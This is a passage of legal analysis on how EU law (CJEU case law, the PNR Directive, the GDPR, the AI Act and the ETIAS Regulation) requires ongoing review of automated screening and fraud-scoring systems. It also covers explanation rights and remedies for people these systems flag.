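The CJEU's *Schrems* (2015) concerned a European Commission decision that had been in force since 2000. The decision found that personal data were adequately protected when sent to US companies that had signed up to a set of privacy principles called Safe Harbour. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, asked the Irish data protection authority to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The authority rejected his complaint, partly because of the Commission's decision.

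The Court held that the Commission must periodically check whether such a finding is still "factually and legally justified", because the level of protection in a country can change. It must also check whenever evidence raises a doubt. A court that examines the decision must take account of events since the Commission adopted it, so the decision can become invalid without anyone amending it.

The case also shows that a check achieves little if nobody acts on it. In 2013, the Commission found that US authorities could use the transferred data beyond what national security strictly required. But its decision allowing the transfers remained in force until the Court declared it invalid in October 2015.

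Under the same judgment, earlier approval does not protect a practice from later examination. A data protection authority must examine a complaint like Schrems's with due diligence even if the Commission has already approved the transfers. The authority cannot set aside the Commission's decision, but if it finds the complaint justified, it must be able to bring the matter before a national court. The CJEU added that self-certification by companies is reliable only if someone can effectively detect and punish violations. The court was discussing Safe Harbour, but the point applies equally to the AI Act, which lets most providers assess their own high-risk systems.

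In Opinion 1/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended continuing review to screening criteria and databases. In their joint reviews, the EU and Canada had to examine whether these were reliable and up to date, "taking account of statistical data and results of international research". Statistics show how a rule performs in Canada, while research may show that another country has found a similar rule useless or discriminatory.

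The Court allowed Canada to test its criteria on all passengers' data because it considered this testing directly related to the border checks. The PNR Directive also lets Passenger Information Units analyse bookings to update their criteria, but the units may keep all passengers' data for only six months. A unit that wants to compare this summer's results with last summer's must therefore save anonymous totals before it deletes the bookings.

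In its 2020 judgment on the French surveillance laws, the CJEU required a "regular re-examination" of the criteria and databases used to analyse communications data. A government may order that analysis only for a limited period, so each renewal is an opportunity to review the results. But criteria for screening passengers have no expiry date, so they stay in use until someone decides to review them.

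*Ligue des droits humains* requires units that review passenger criteria to update them as circumstances change and to use their experience to reduce the number of false positives "as much as possible". The CJEU linked this duty to strict necessity. If a unit knows from experience that a narrower rule would find the same suspects, it flags more people than necessary by keeping the old one, so a criterion that was lawful at first can become unlawful. The Court also held that the standards for criteria and databases apply throughout the processing, and a unit that discovers discrimination therefore cannot wait for the next scheduled review to address it.

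The judgments differ on who should carry out the review. Passenger Information Units review their own criteria together with the authorities that receive the hits, and the EU and Canada jointly review theirs. But in the French copyright case, the CJEU required a third party independent of the copyright authority to examine the authority's system at regular intervals. The third party must verify the system's integrity, its safeguards against misuse, and its "effectiveness and reliability in detecting potential offending conduct".

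A scheme against illegal downloads must have a regular independent inspection, but oddly the Court set no such timetable for the screening of air passengers. The inspection may compensate for the lack of prior review in most copyright cases, but that would not explain the difference, because routine passenger screening has no prior review either. Member States would do well to require regular independent inspections of their passenger screening units too. The French litigation offers little guidance on how to conduct them, because the Conseil d'État's 2026 ruling, as EDRi reports it, was based on the separation of data and on prior review.

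### How often is "regularly"?

The Court has not set an interval for reassessment. The most specific advice, in the EDPB's 2025 statement, concerns the selection of flights within the EU for screening. The statement generally recommends that authorities reassess each selection within six months of the last assessment, although another period may be acceptable if the circumstances justify it.

The statement also recommends a follow-up system, automated if possible, so that a selection does not continue just because everyone has forgotten it. For example, if a Member State screens a holiday route because traffickers use it in summer, and the airline stops flying it in October, the system should drop the route automatically or bring it back for reassessment in time. Authorities should also be able to reassess a selection at short notice and have a contact point where staff can report changes.

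This advice does not cover criteria. It would still be sensible to review them at least every six months, because after that the unit has to delete most of the bookings it could use to test a revised rule. Criteria aimed at smugglers who change their methods within weeks need more frequent review.

### What must supervisors be able to see?

The CJEU held that the data protection authority may investigate, inspect and audit the criteria and databases, and that the unit's data protection officer must also have access to them. These checks require more than a list of the current criteria. If the unit changed a rule in March, an inspector who arrives in June needs both versions, the reason for the change and the hits each version produced.

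Under the PNR Directive, the unit must keep records of at least the collection, consultation, disclosure and erasure of data. Records of consultation and disclosure must show the purpose and time and, as far as possible, who looked at the data and who received them. The unit must give these records to the data protection authority on request. The EDPB confirmed that the unit must keep each record for five years, even though it now has to delete most bookings much earlier. The records may be used only for verification, self-monitoring, ensuring data integrity and security, and auditing, so the police cannot search them for leads.

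An officer who finds unlawful processing may refer the matter to the data protection authority. This power matters because the officer works for the unit and cannot order it to stop. The CJEU also required Member States to give the officer, the authority and the unit the staff and equipment they need for their checks. An officer with access to 40 criteria, for example, also needs time to study them and someone to help with the statistics.

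The Directive's reporting duty is too weak to reveal a bad criterion, because a unit can supply the required figures without knowing which of its criteria work. Member States must send the Commission yearly statistics, but these need to cover only the number of passengers whose data the units collected and exchanged, and the number identified for further examination.

### What would a useful review look like?

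Suppose a unit has screened one million passengers with three criteria over six months. For every hit, it logs the criterion and its version, the official's decision and reasons, and what the police later reported. The unit also has anonymous totals for all passengers, including those it did not flag. Without these totals, it could count the hits in a group but not calculate how likely a member of that group was to be flagged.

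| Criterion | Hits | Passed on after human review | Police found evidence of serious crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: late cash booking on a drug courier route | 1,200 | 60 | 12 |
| B: booking through an agency that traffickers use | 300 | 90 | 25 |
| C: too much luggage for the length of the stay | 1,500 | 15 | 0 |

Overall, officials discarded about 95% of the hits, which makes the whole system look poor. The separate discard rates of 95% for A, 70% for B and 99% for C are more useful. B has the lowest rate, so the unit can keep it for now.

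Criterion A should be changed, because 700 of its 1,200 logged hits concerned people travelling with young children, and officials passed on none of them. If the unit had treated young children on the booking as an exonerating circumstance, A would have produced 500 hits and still found the same 60 people. The unit should not copy this exception into criterion B, because a child on the booking may be a victim of trafficking.

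The unit should withdraw criterion C, which produced no evidence of crime. C also flagged 1.2% of passengers from one country (600 of 50,000) but less than 0.1% of the others (900 of 950,000). Nationality may well be a proxy for ethnic origin here, and the unit has no results to justify the difference.

These figures do not show whom the software missed. The benefits agency could find out by investigating a random sample of the claims its model did not flag. If 21 of 2,000 sampled claims were fraudulent, the model probably missed about 2,000 among the 190,000 it did not flag. Honest people would be investigated for no reason, so the agency should keep the sample small and start with documents it already holds. A Passenger Information Unit cannot refer travellers to the police at random, because it needs a reasonable suspicion. It can only look at people the police caught in some other way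 and check why its criteria did not flag them.

The unit should suspend the automated screening altogether if, for example, the log does not record which criterion produced a hit, a database connection has delivered cancelled alerts for months, or officials have confirmed most of the invented bookings that the unit inserted to test them. In such cases, nobody can tell which hits are sound, and the human check that the Court treated as essential is not working.

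EU law sets no error rate at which a unit must act. The unit should therefore write down its own limits before it looks at the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds.

### What does the AI Act require after launch?

The AI Act divides the work between the company that provides the fraud model and the agency that deploys it.

| Duty | Who bears it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Build automatic logging into the system | Provider | 12 |
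| Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | 19 and 26 |
| Monitor the system in use and suspend it if it presents a risk | Deployer | 26 |
| Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Provider | 72 |
| Report serious incidents | Provider, after an alert from the deployer where the deployer finds the incident | 73 and 26 |
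| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not conform | Provider | 20 |

In practice, all of this will apply to the fraud model from December 2027 at the earliest, including the duties in Articles 72 and 73, which the EU did not formally postpone.

The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and follow how the system operates. For remote biometric identification, the Act specifically requires the log to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For the fraud model, the company has to decide what to record. The agency should ask in its contract for the score, the model version and the official's decision on each claim, since it could not calculate error rates without them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to compare one year with the next.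 Other laws can require a longer period, and data protection law can require a shorter one.

The agency must monitor the model according to the company's instructions. If it has reason to believe that the model may present a risk even when officials follow those instructions, it must suspend use and inform the company and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A risk here means possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the agency must again set its own limits.

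Article 72 requires the company to carry out continuing post-market monitoring. It must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse information from the agencies that use its model, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. A company with ten customers may notice a pattern too faint for any one of them to see. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, so a company that sells them screening software may learn much less about its errors.

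A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The company must report it as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

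- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

Suppose the agency finds that its model wrongly flags single parents three times as often as other claimants. If most of these parents are women, this may be indirect sex discrimination, which EU law prohibits in many social security schemes. The agency would then have to alert the company immediately, and the company would have to report the incident to the authority.

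The weakness of the reporting time limit is that it depends on awareness. Discrimination by a model causes no accident that would reveal it, and each claimant sees only her own letter. An agency that never calculates rates by group may never learn that it has anything to report, so the reporting duty depends on effective monitoring.

After reporting, the company must investigate without delay. It may not first change the system in a way that could hide the cause from the authority. If the model does not meet the Act's requirements, the company must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and tell its other customers, so a problem discovered by one agency can lead to protection for claimants elsewhere.

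### What can the authorities do?

Market surveillance authorities can demand the company's documentation and the data it used to train and test the model. They may see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and their other tests were insufficient. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system.

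An authority can also require measures when a system meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. The CE marking therefore does not prevent an authority from acting, much as the Commission's approval of data transfers to the United States did not prevent review in *Schrems*. The EDPS is the responsible authority for systems that EU institutions use.

Article 77 gives equality bodies and other authorities that enforce fundamental rights access to the documentation that the Act requires for stand-alone high-risk systems. They must need the documents to fulfil their mandate, and they have to involve the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not show whether the model discriminates, the equality body can ask that authority to organise a technical test. The power to request a test could be the most valuable one in the Act for claimants, because an equality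 body may understand discrimination law far better than a product inspector does but seldom has the means to test software.

Article 58 of the GDPR already gives data protection authorities strong powers over the fraud model. They can audit it, enter premises, and obtain all the personal data and information they need. They can also order changes or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. Such a ban can take effect quickly. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was then unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

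For police data, the authority's powers depend more on national law. The Law Enforcement Directive requires Member States to give the authority "effective" corrective powers but mentions a ban only as an example. If a Passenger Information Unit kept using a discriminatory criterion, a power merely to warn it could hardly be called effective.

### Are the authorities ready?

Member States had to designate their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, but several missed the deadline. Member States must also give these authorities enough money and qualified staff, and report to the Commission on those resources every two years.

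Some member states had still not designated their supervisors a year after the deadline. Denmark had not done so when rules on chatbots and manipulated images took effect, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report of 6 August, so Danes had no national body to complain to about violations. One country's delay does not show how many of the other 26 member states are ready, but Denmark is wealthy and highly digitalised, so a lack of money or expertise probably does not fully explain it.

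The EU unit that evaluates the most advanced AI models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That unit does not inspect benefits agencies or border police, so its size indicates little about national resources. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

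For the next year, a claimant's best chance of an outside inspection is the data protection authority, which every Member State already has. Many of these authorities will also have to supervise police and border systems under the AI Act. If governments don't give them more staff for this, they will have less time to inspect the systems already in use.

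## What can an affected person learn and challenge afterwards?

Supervisors can demand a system's logs, but the person affected usually starts with only a letter. Suppose the benefits agency suspends a single mother's payments after its fraud model gives her a high score. She needs to know why the agency suspects her, and a judge needs evidence to test the agency's explanation. The judge can reconstruct what happened if the agency kept the score, the model version, the input data and the official's notes, but not if it has since replaced the model and kept only a copy of the letter.

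Hofmann and Pflücke therefore connect the duty to give reasons with traceable records. They argue that decisions made with software should come with fuller reasons than usual, because software works with probabilities, whereas people tend to explain decisions by causes. If an official writes that the woman failed to declare a second job, she can dispute that reason. A score of 83 out of 100 means only that past claims with similar data often turned out to be fraudulent.

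### The duty to give reasons

A formally correct decision can reveal very little, as two visa refusals show. The CJEU's *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), usually cited as *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, concerned an Egyptian man who wanted to visit his parents-in-law in the Netherlands and a Syrian woman whose children lived there. Before issuing certain visas, a Member State must consult other Member States, which have seven days to object. Hungary objected to the man's visa and Germany to the woman's, so the Dutch minister refused both.

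The minister used a standard form with 11 boxes and ticked the sixth, which covered threats to public policy, internal security, public health or the international relations of any Member State. The applicants could not tell which country considered them a threat, or to which of these interests. R.N.N.S. learned only during his court case that Hungary had objected. He then asked Hungarian diplomats in several countries for the reasons but got no explanation.

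The CJEU held that Article 47 of the Charter, on effective remedies, entitles people to find out the reasons for a decision, either from the decision itself or on request. People need the reasons to defend themselves and to decide whether to go to court, and judges need the reasons to review the decision. The Dutch authorities therefore had to name the objecting state and the specific ground and, where appropriate, give the essence of the reasons. They also had to tell the applicants whom to ask about remedies in that state.

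A court reviewing a visa refusal must examine all the factual and legal material in the file, not just the reason ticked on the refusal form. But visa authorities have broad discretion, so the court checks only whether the decision has a sufficiently solid factual basis and contains no manifest error.

The Dutch court also cannot decide whether Hungary's objection was justified. It can check that the objection concerned this R.N.N.S. and not someone else, and that the Dutch authorities gave proper reasons. He has to contest the objection itself in a Hungarian court. Dutch law must ensure that no court finally dismisses his appeal before he has had a practical chance to exercise his rights. It could do this, for instance, by letting the Hungarian authorities take part in the Dutch proceedings.

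According to Frasca, this division complicates the right to a remedy. Someone who wants to make a family visit may need lawyers in two countries to challenge one refusal, which is a heavy burden. By contrast, when national authorities and EU bodies decide jointly, the Court has tended to treat the procedure as a single process reviewed by the courts of one legal system, according to MediaLaws' *Judicial Review in Diagonal Composite Procedures after Case C-97/23*.

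The judgment does not mention software behind the objections. Its reasoning still applies when an authority acts on a result from another country's system, because the person affected has the same need to know where the result came from. If an objection rested only on a risk score, telling the applicant that they scored highly would hardly convey the essence of the reasons.

### What can a passenger see?

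In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court applied similar reasoning to passenger screening, but distinguished between what a passenger can learn from the authorities and what she can learn in court. The EDPB quotes both passages in its 2025 statement.

If the police question the passenger from Montreal because her booking met a criterion, the authorities need not at this stage show her the criteria or the programs that apply them. But they must ensure that she "is able to understand how those criteria and those programs work", so that she can decide whether to go to court, for example because she suspects discrimination. The same applies to the criteria that officials use to review hits.

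The authorities would have to tell her more than that her booking matched a risk profile. They could explain that the rules combine facts about routes, payment and booking times, that investigators derived the rules from earlier smuggling cases, and that an official looked for innocent explanations before passing on the hit. She would then understand the method without learning that a cash payment within two days of departure triggers a check.

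If she goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work, and so must she, unless the case involves a threat to State security. Read literally, this rule means that a unit cannot withhold a drug-smuggling criterion from her just because disclosure would make it less useful. The rule deals reasonably with the risk of evasion, because few people will sue to discover one criterion, and the unit can replace it afterwards. But she has to decide whether to pay for a lawsuit before she knows which criterion she is challenging.

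The EDPB recommends that authorities adopt clear and precise regulations, with procedural safeguards, for balancing secrecy against the rights to data protection and an effective remedy. It does not specify what those regulations should contain. They could state who may withhold information, require a written reason, and ensure that the passenger receives a summary of anything only the judge may see. Without such regulations, the office that wrote a criterion would probably also decide how much to reveal about it.

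A passenger may never discover that the software flagged her. If the police refuse her request for access to her data, the Law Enforcement Directive lets her ask the data protection authority to check on her behalf. The authority may tell her only that it has made the necessary checks and that she can go to court. In 2023, the Court of Justice confirmed that she can challenge the outcome, although she would have little idea what to argue.

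### What counts as an explanation?

For decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) interprets this right. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information she received also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

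In 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had not explained enough. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce that ruling. The city refused, even though the company had told her nothing more. Another court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

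The CJEU held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced its result. This right is mainly meant to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. The company must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It must also explain why its real assessment differed from the favourable one it had shown her.

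Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not use either to contest a decision, even though both may be accurate. A company must explain its system even when the system is complex.

The Court's alternative, explaining how different data would have changed the result, could be more useful to CK. Suppose the operator accepts customers with at least 600 points and CK has 560. The company could tell her that she would have scored 610 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has lived there for four years, she knows that the company's record of this needs correcting.

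Such an explanation can be true and still leave out the most important fact. The model might also have deducted 60 points for her postcode, and a company that chooses which comparison to give her can omit this. An adequate explanation should therefore cover the factors that most affected her score, including those she cannot change.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets, and Austrian law generally excluded access that would reveal them. The CJEU rejected this general exclusion because the data protection authority or the court must weigh the interests in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data. A judge could therefore check, without giving CK other customers' files, whether customers with similar data received similar scores.

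This is better than letting the company judge its own claim to secrecy, but CK may have to rely on an authority or judge who understands the model less well than the company does. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, points out that selective disclosure may make it harder for individuals to look for bias or error. He reports that national courts disagree about whether Article 15(1)(h) applies outside Article 22. If an official really made the decision to suspend the single mother's payments, the agency may therefore argue that she has no right to an explanation of the score.

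Companies must also give some information before a dispute arises. In March 2022, the Swedish data protection authority fined Klarna Bank. The bank's privacy notice listed the types of data it used for credit decisions, but according to Mike, the authority also expected the notice to explain which circumstances always lead to a refusal. A customer who knows, for instance, that any unpaid debt leads to refusal can check her record before she applies.

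### What does the AI Act add?

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap for decisions in which a human is really involved. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

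The single mother could use this right even if an official spent half an hour on her file. The agency would have to explain, for example, that the score led to the investigation, that the official saw the score before reading the file, and that an unexplained bank transfer led to the suspension. She would then know whether to challenge the official's findings, the use of the score, or both.

The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, AI in regulated products, or a checklist that falls outside the Act. EU or national law may restrict it, which is likely to matter most for the police. It also does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right, so Article 15 of the GDPR remains the main source of that right for automated decisions.

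Article 86 is also limited to decisions "taken by the deployer". If a Passenger Information Unit runs the software and the police then detain a passenger, the police may argue that they did not deploy the system, and the unit may argue that it did not take the decision. The Court closed a similar gap between a credit agency and a bank in the SCHUFA case, and it could interpret Article 86 the same way, but the wording makes this harder.

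The Omnibus did not formally postpone Article 86, but in practice the right will not help the single mother before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. If the grace period for older systems covers the agency's model, she may have the right while the company and the agency are still exempt from many of the duties that would produce the information she wants.

### Can a person challenge the software itself?

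Hofmann and Pflücke point out that software is not a "legal act", which is an obstacle for a claimant who would prefer to challenge the model directly because it caused the problem. This affects both remedies and the requirement that a law authorise any interference with rights.

The EU Courts can annul an act of an EU institution or agency only if it is meant to have legal effects. In a case against such an act, a party can also argue that the general EU act behind it is unlawful, which is called a plea of illegality. A program is neither a decision addressed to anyone nor a general legal act, so nobody can ask the EU Courts to annul the code of an EU agency's risk model, however much the model influences the agency's decisions. National law determines what people can challenge in national courts, but code is hard to challenge there too if the court reviews only decisions and regulations.

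A claimant can instead challenge the individual decision. Hofmann and Pflücke explain that if a preparatory step cannot be challenged separately, the court must be able to review it together with the final act. The single mother can therefore argue that the suspension is unlawful because the score behind it was discriminatory. This route depends heavily on the agency's records, because if the file does not mention the score, she may not know that she has this argument.

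The alternative is to challenge the act that authorises the system. In its 2020 judgment on French surveillance, the Court required effective review of the decision ordering automated analysis, and Hofmann and Pflücke infer that people must also be able to have the criteria reviewed. Review is easier when an authority adopts its criteria in a written decision, which a court can examine and, if national law allows, annul.

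A Dutch case shows that this route can work even if the model stays secret. SyRI was a government system that linked records from several agencies to detect benefit and tax fraud. Civil society organisations challenged the legislation behind it, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government's refusal to disclose the risk model helped the claimants win, because the court objected that it could not verify how the system worked.

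General information about a system is no substitute for reasons in an individual case, because a person needs to know what the software did with her own data. Since 2016, French law has let people ask for the criteria and weights behind an algorithm-based administrative decision. Hofmann and Pflücke describe the early experience with this law as not very promising and expect such information to reveal even less about general-purpose AI.

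### Errors that no single claimant can see

In the earlier example, the fraud model wrongly flags honest single parents at a far higher rate than other honest claimants, 3,600 of them in all. None of them can tell from their letter whether the agency made one mistake or thousands. If 100 complain and the agency restores their payments, the other 3,500 receive nothing, no court has ruled on the model, and the agency can flag a similar number next year.

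A claimant who wins in court may change very little. The judge can annul the suspension of her benefits because the official overlooked a document, without considering how the model treats single parents. To prove discrimination, she would need figures for thousands of claims, but the right of access covers only her own data.

Organisations can sometimes get evidence that would be useless to most individuals. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the government had to give Civio, a transparency foundation, the source code of BOSCO, which checks whether households qualify for a discount on electricity. The ruling is consistent with the Austrian case. A customer who has lost a discount would learn little from source code, but a foundation with programmers can test it on many hypothetical households and find a rule that wrongly excludes some of them.

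The GDPR allows a person to authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on her behalf. Member States may also let organisations act without anyone's authorisation, and the Court of Justice held in 2022 that they then do not have to identify a particular victim. Such actions are well suited to hidden discrimination, because the people affected may not know about it. The Law Enforcement Directive provides only for organisations that a person has authorised, so action against a police system depends more on national law.

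The EU directive on representative actions lets approved organisations seek court orders and compensation for groups of consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. But it applies only to traders, so it could help customers of a credit agency but probably not people whose benefits a public agency has stopped.

*A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* examines the Belgian passenger data case as a lawsuit meant to change the law. The Ligue des droits humains did not have to find a passenger whom the software had wrongly flagged, and it obtained rules that protect everyone who flies. However, a case against a statute seldom reveals how a system works in practice. The judgment prohibits criteria that disadvantage an ethnic group, but it did not establish whether any Belgian criterion had done so.

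A complaint to the data protection authority can fill some of this gap. The single mother does not need to prove a pattern, because the authority can compare thousands of cases itself. Any changes it orders also protect people who never complained. Under the GDPR, the authority must investigate her complaint to an appropriate extent, and she can go to court if she hears nothing for three months. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the AI Act. That authority must take her complaint into account, but the Act does not expressly entitle her to a decision on it.

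National law may require a person to file a complaint before going to court. In *Puškár*, a Slovak case from 2017, the Court of Justice accepted such a rule because it can reduce the courts' workload and make proceedings more efficient. The complaint procedure must not cause substantial delay or excessive cost, and the time limit for going to court must not run out while the complaint is pending.

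De Gregorio and Demková (2024) warn in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age* that the growing number of procedures makes remedies fragmented and uncertain. The single mother might have to contest the suspension in an administrative court, ask the data protection authority about the score, and send her complaint about the model to the market surveillance authority. An equality body may be the best place to report the discrimination. Each could see part of the problem and assume another would deal with the rest. De Gregorio and Demková call for clearer cooperation between these institutions. At a minimum, an authority that receives her complaint should pass it on to any other responsible authority, so she does not have to work out which law the model has broken.

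## How do these checks fit together in the EU travel authorisation system?

Suppose the passenger from Montreal is Canadian and wants to visit Brussels again. Canadians do not need a visa for a short stay, but *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) will require her to obtain a travel authorisation online before she flies. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen her application against databases and risk profiles. The legislature wrote many of the checks on this system into the Regulation itself, whereas the CJEU had to read most such checks into the PNR Directive.

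ETIAS has not started. In August 2026 the EU postponed the launch indefinitely because of technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, which registers non-EU travellers at the border (Corry, 2026, *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*). According to *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026), there was still no date by 17 October, and a launch in 2026 had become unlikely. Nobody knows yet, therefore, how often the system will flag people wrongly.

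### Which databases does the software search?

The applicant enters her name, date and place of birth, sex, nationality, address, level of education and occupation, among other details. She also answers questions about criminal convictions, stays in conflict zones and orders to leave a country. In Article 20, the European Union (2018) lists the databases that the software compares with her details:

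| Source | What can produce a hit |
|---|---|
| ETIAS itself | An earlier refusal, or the same passport used under another identity |
| Schengen Information System (SIS) | A lost or stolen passport, an entry ban or an arrest warrant |
| Entry/Exit System | A past overstay or refusal of entry |
| Visa Information System | A refused, annulled or revoked short-stay visa |
| Eurodac, the asylum database | Any registration |
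| Europol data | Any match |
| Two Interpol databases | A lost or stolen passport, or one linked to an Interpol notice |
| ETIAS watchlist | A match with someone suspected of terrorism or serious crime, or thought likely to commit it |

*Regulation (EU) 2021/1152 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) later set the conditions for access to the other EU databases. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the amendments also extended the period covered by the question about convictions from 10 to 15 years, and from 20 to 25 years for terrorism.

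The ETIAS Regulation names the databases, so it meets the Court's demand for clear rules better than the PNR Directive did. But its list is much wider than the one the Court allowed for passenger screening, which is limited to databases on people and objects sought or under alert. Part of the difference is defensible, because ETIAS also serves to control migration and a past overstay is relevant to that. Including Eurodac is harder to defend, because applying for asylum is lawful, yet a past applicant's registration alone produces a hit.

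If the software finds nothing, it issues the authorisation without human involvement. Palmiotto argues that Article 22 of the GDPR covers these favourable decisions too because, unlike the Law Enforcement Directive, it does not mention "adverse" effects. If so, automatic approvals need a legal basis with suitable safeguards. The Regulation provides the legal basis, and applicants who get an authorisation have little reason to complain about the safeguards.

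### Who decides what counts as a risk?

The software also applies screening rules, which can flag people who appear in no database. Article 33 describes these rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling", and several bodies help to write them.

The Commission first defines in more detail the security, illegal immigration and high epidemic risks that the system should look for. It must base these definitions on listed kinds of evidence, such as abnormal rates of overstaying in a group of travellers, correlations between answers on the form and later overstaying, and threat information from Member States. Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's act within two months.

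The Commission sets out the specific risks in a second act. A committee of Member State representatives votes on the draft, and the Commission may not adopt it if the committee gives no opinion. The Commission must review the specific risks at least every six months.

The ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, then turns the risks into indicators, which may combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation. For example, if the Commission identified overstaying by seasonal workers from a certain country as a risk, the unit could flag men of that nationality aged 18 to 30 who live in a particular city and work in agriculture. The unit must assess an indicator before using it and consult the Screening Board, made up of representatives of the national ETIAS units, Frontex and Europol. The Board only advises, so it cannot veto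 an indicator.

The Commission adopted the first act, a delegated decision on the three kinds of risk, in November 2021. ETIAS cannot start until both acts are in place.

Commission acts of this kind are normally published, but the Regulation does not require the Central Unit to publish its indicators. An applicant can therefore learn that ETIAS may take her nationality into account, but not whether it does. Published statistics will include quarterly figures on refusals by nationality and ground. These could show an unusually high refusal rate for one nationality, but not whether an indicator is the reason.

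The two Commission acts partly answer Hofmann's objection that software is not law, because they define the risks in law before anyone programs them. However, the Central Unit, which is part of Frontex, still has considerable discretion because it chooses the combination of facts that determines who is flagged.

### Do the indicators meet the Court's standards?

Article 33 requires indicators to be targeted and proportionate. The Central Unit may never base them on information revealing race, ethnic or social origin, religion, political opinion, disability, property or several other characteristics. It also may not base an indicator solely on sex or age. The text has no such rule for nationality, although an indicator that flagged every citizen of a country would be difficult to justify as targeted.

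Some of the permitted data are closely related to the prohibited characteristics. Education and occupation reveal a good deal about social origin, and a city of residence combined with a nationality can suggest that an applicant belongs to an ethnic minority. Article 14 prohibits processing that results in discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, even if the indicator is neutral. But the application form does not collect data on ethnicity, so the Central Unit would have difficulty measuring such discrimination. Passenger Information Units face a similar difficulty.

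More seriously, none of the permitted data describes conduct. Passenger criteria can meet the Court's reasonable suspicion test by using data on how people book and fly, but ETIAS indicators describe only who people are and where they live. They also leave little room for exonerating circumstances, such as a record of leaving on time after earlier visits.

Suppose 1% of all visitors overstay, but 3% of those who match an indicator do. Of every 100 people the indicator flags, 97 would still have left on time. That error rate might be acceptable if a match led only to a quick look at the file, but a match is a weak reason to refuse anyone and falls far short of a reasonable suspicion.

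The Court has not applied its passenger data standards to ETIAS, but the requirement that criteria be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory comes from the Charter, which also protects ETIAS applicants. The Commission could still argue that the standards should be less strict here because ETIAS is different: applicants are asking for permission to enter, the system pursues migration aims as well as security, and a wrong hit usually leads to questions by email rather than by police.

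In 2017, before the Regulation was adopted, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights recommended postponing the screening rules until tests showed that they were necessary and did not produce discriminatory profiling. The EDPS also criticised the Commission for proposing the system without an impact assessment. The legislature kept the screening rules but added a board of fundamental rights experts and a duty to assess every application individually after a hit. These additions address how officials use the profiles, but leave open whether nationality and residence are good enough predictors to justify them.

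### Can the statistics be trusted?

An indicator can also help produce the evidence that supports it, because the Commission may define risks from statistics on earlier ETIAS refusals. For example, suppose that closely examining everyone in two groups of 10,000 applicants would lead to 200 refusals in each group. If an indicator flags everyone in the first group, while officials examine a random tenth of the second, they will refuse about 200 people in the first and 20 in the second. The first group will then look ten times as risky, although the risk is the same in both.

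The border records may be wrong as well. *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* (Corry, 2026) reported in September that nine Member States could delay full enforcement of the Entry/Exit System. If border guards record a visitor's arrival but not her departure, she appears to have overstayed. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 visitors overstay and guards fail to record 2% of the other visitors' departures. Another 1,980 people would then appear to have overstayed, and the overstay rate would look like about 3% instead of 1%. A nationality whose travellers mostly use the affected airports could be treated as a "risk" for this reason alone.

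The Regulation addresses data quality through a mechanism for checking data in ETIAS, with regular reports from eu-LISA, the agency that builds and runs the EU's large databases. These checks will not repair gaps in the Entry/Exit System. Before the Commission uses overstay figures from that system, it should at least find out how many departures each country fails to record.

### What happens after a hit?

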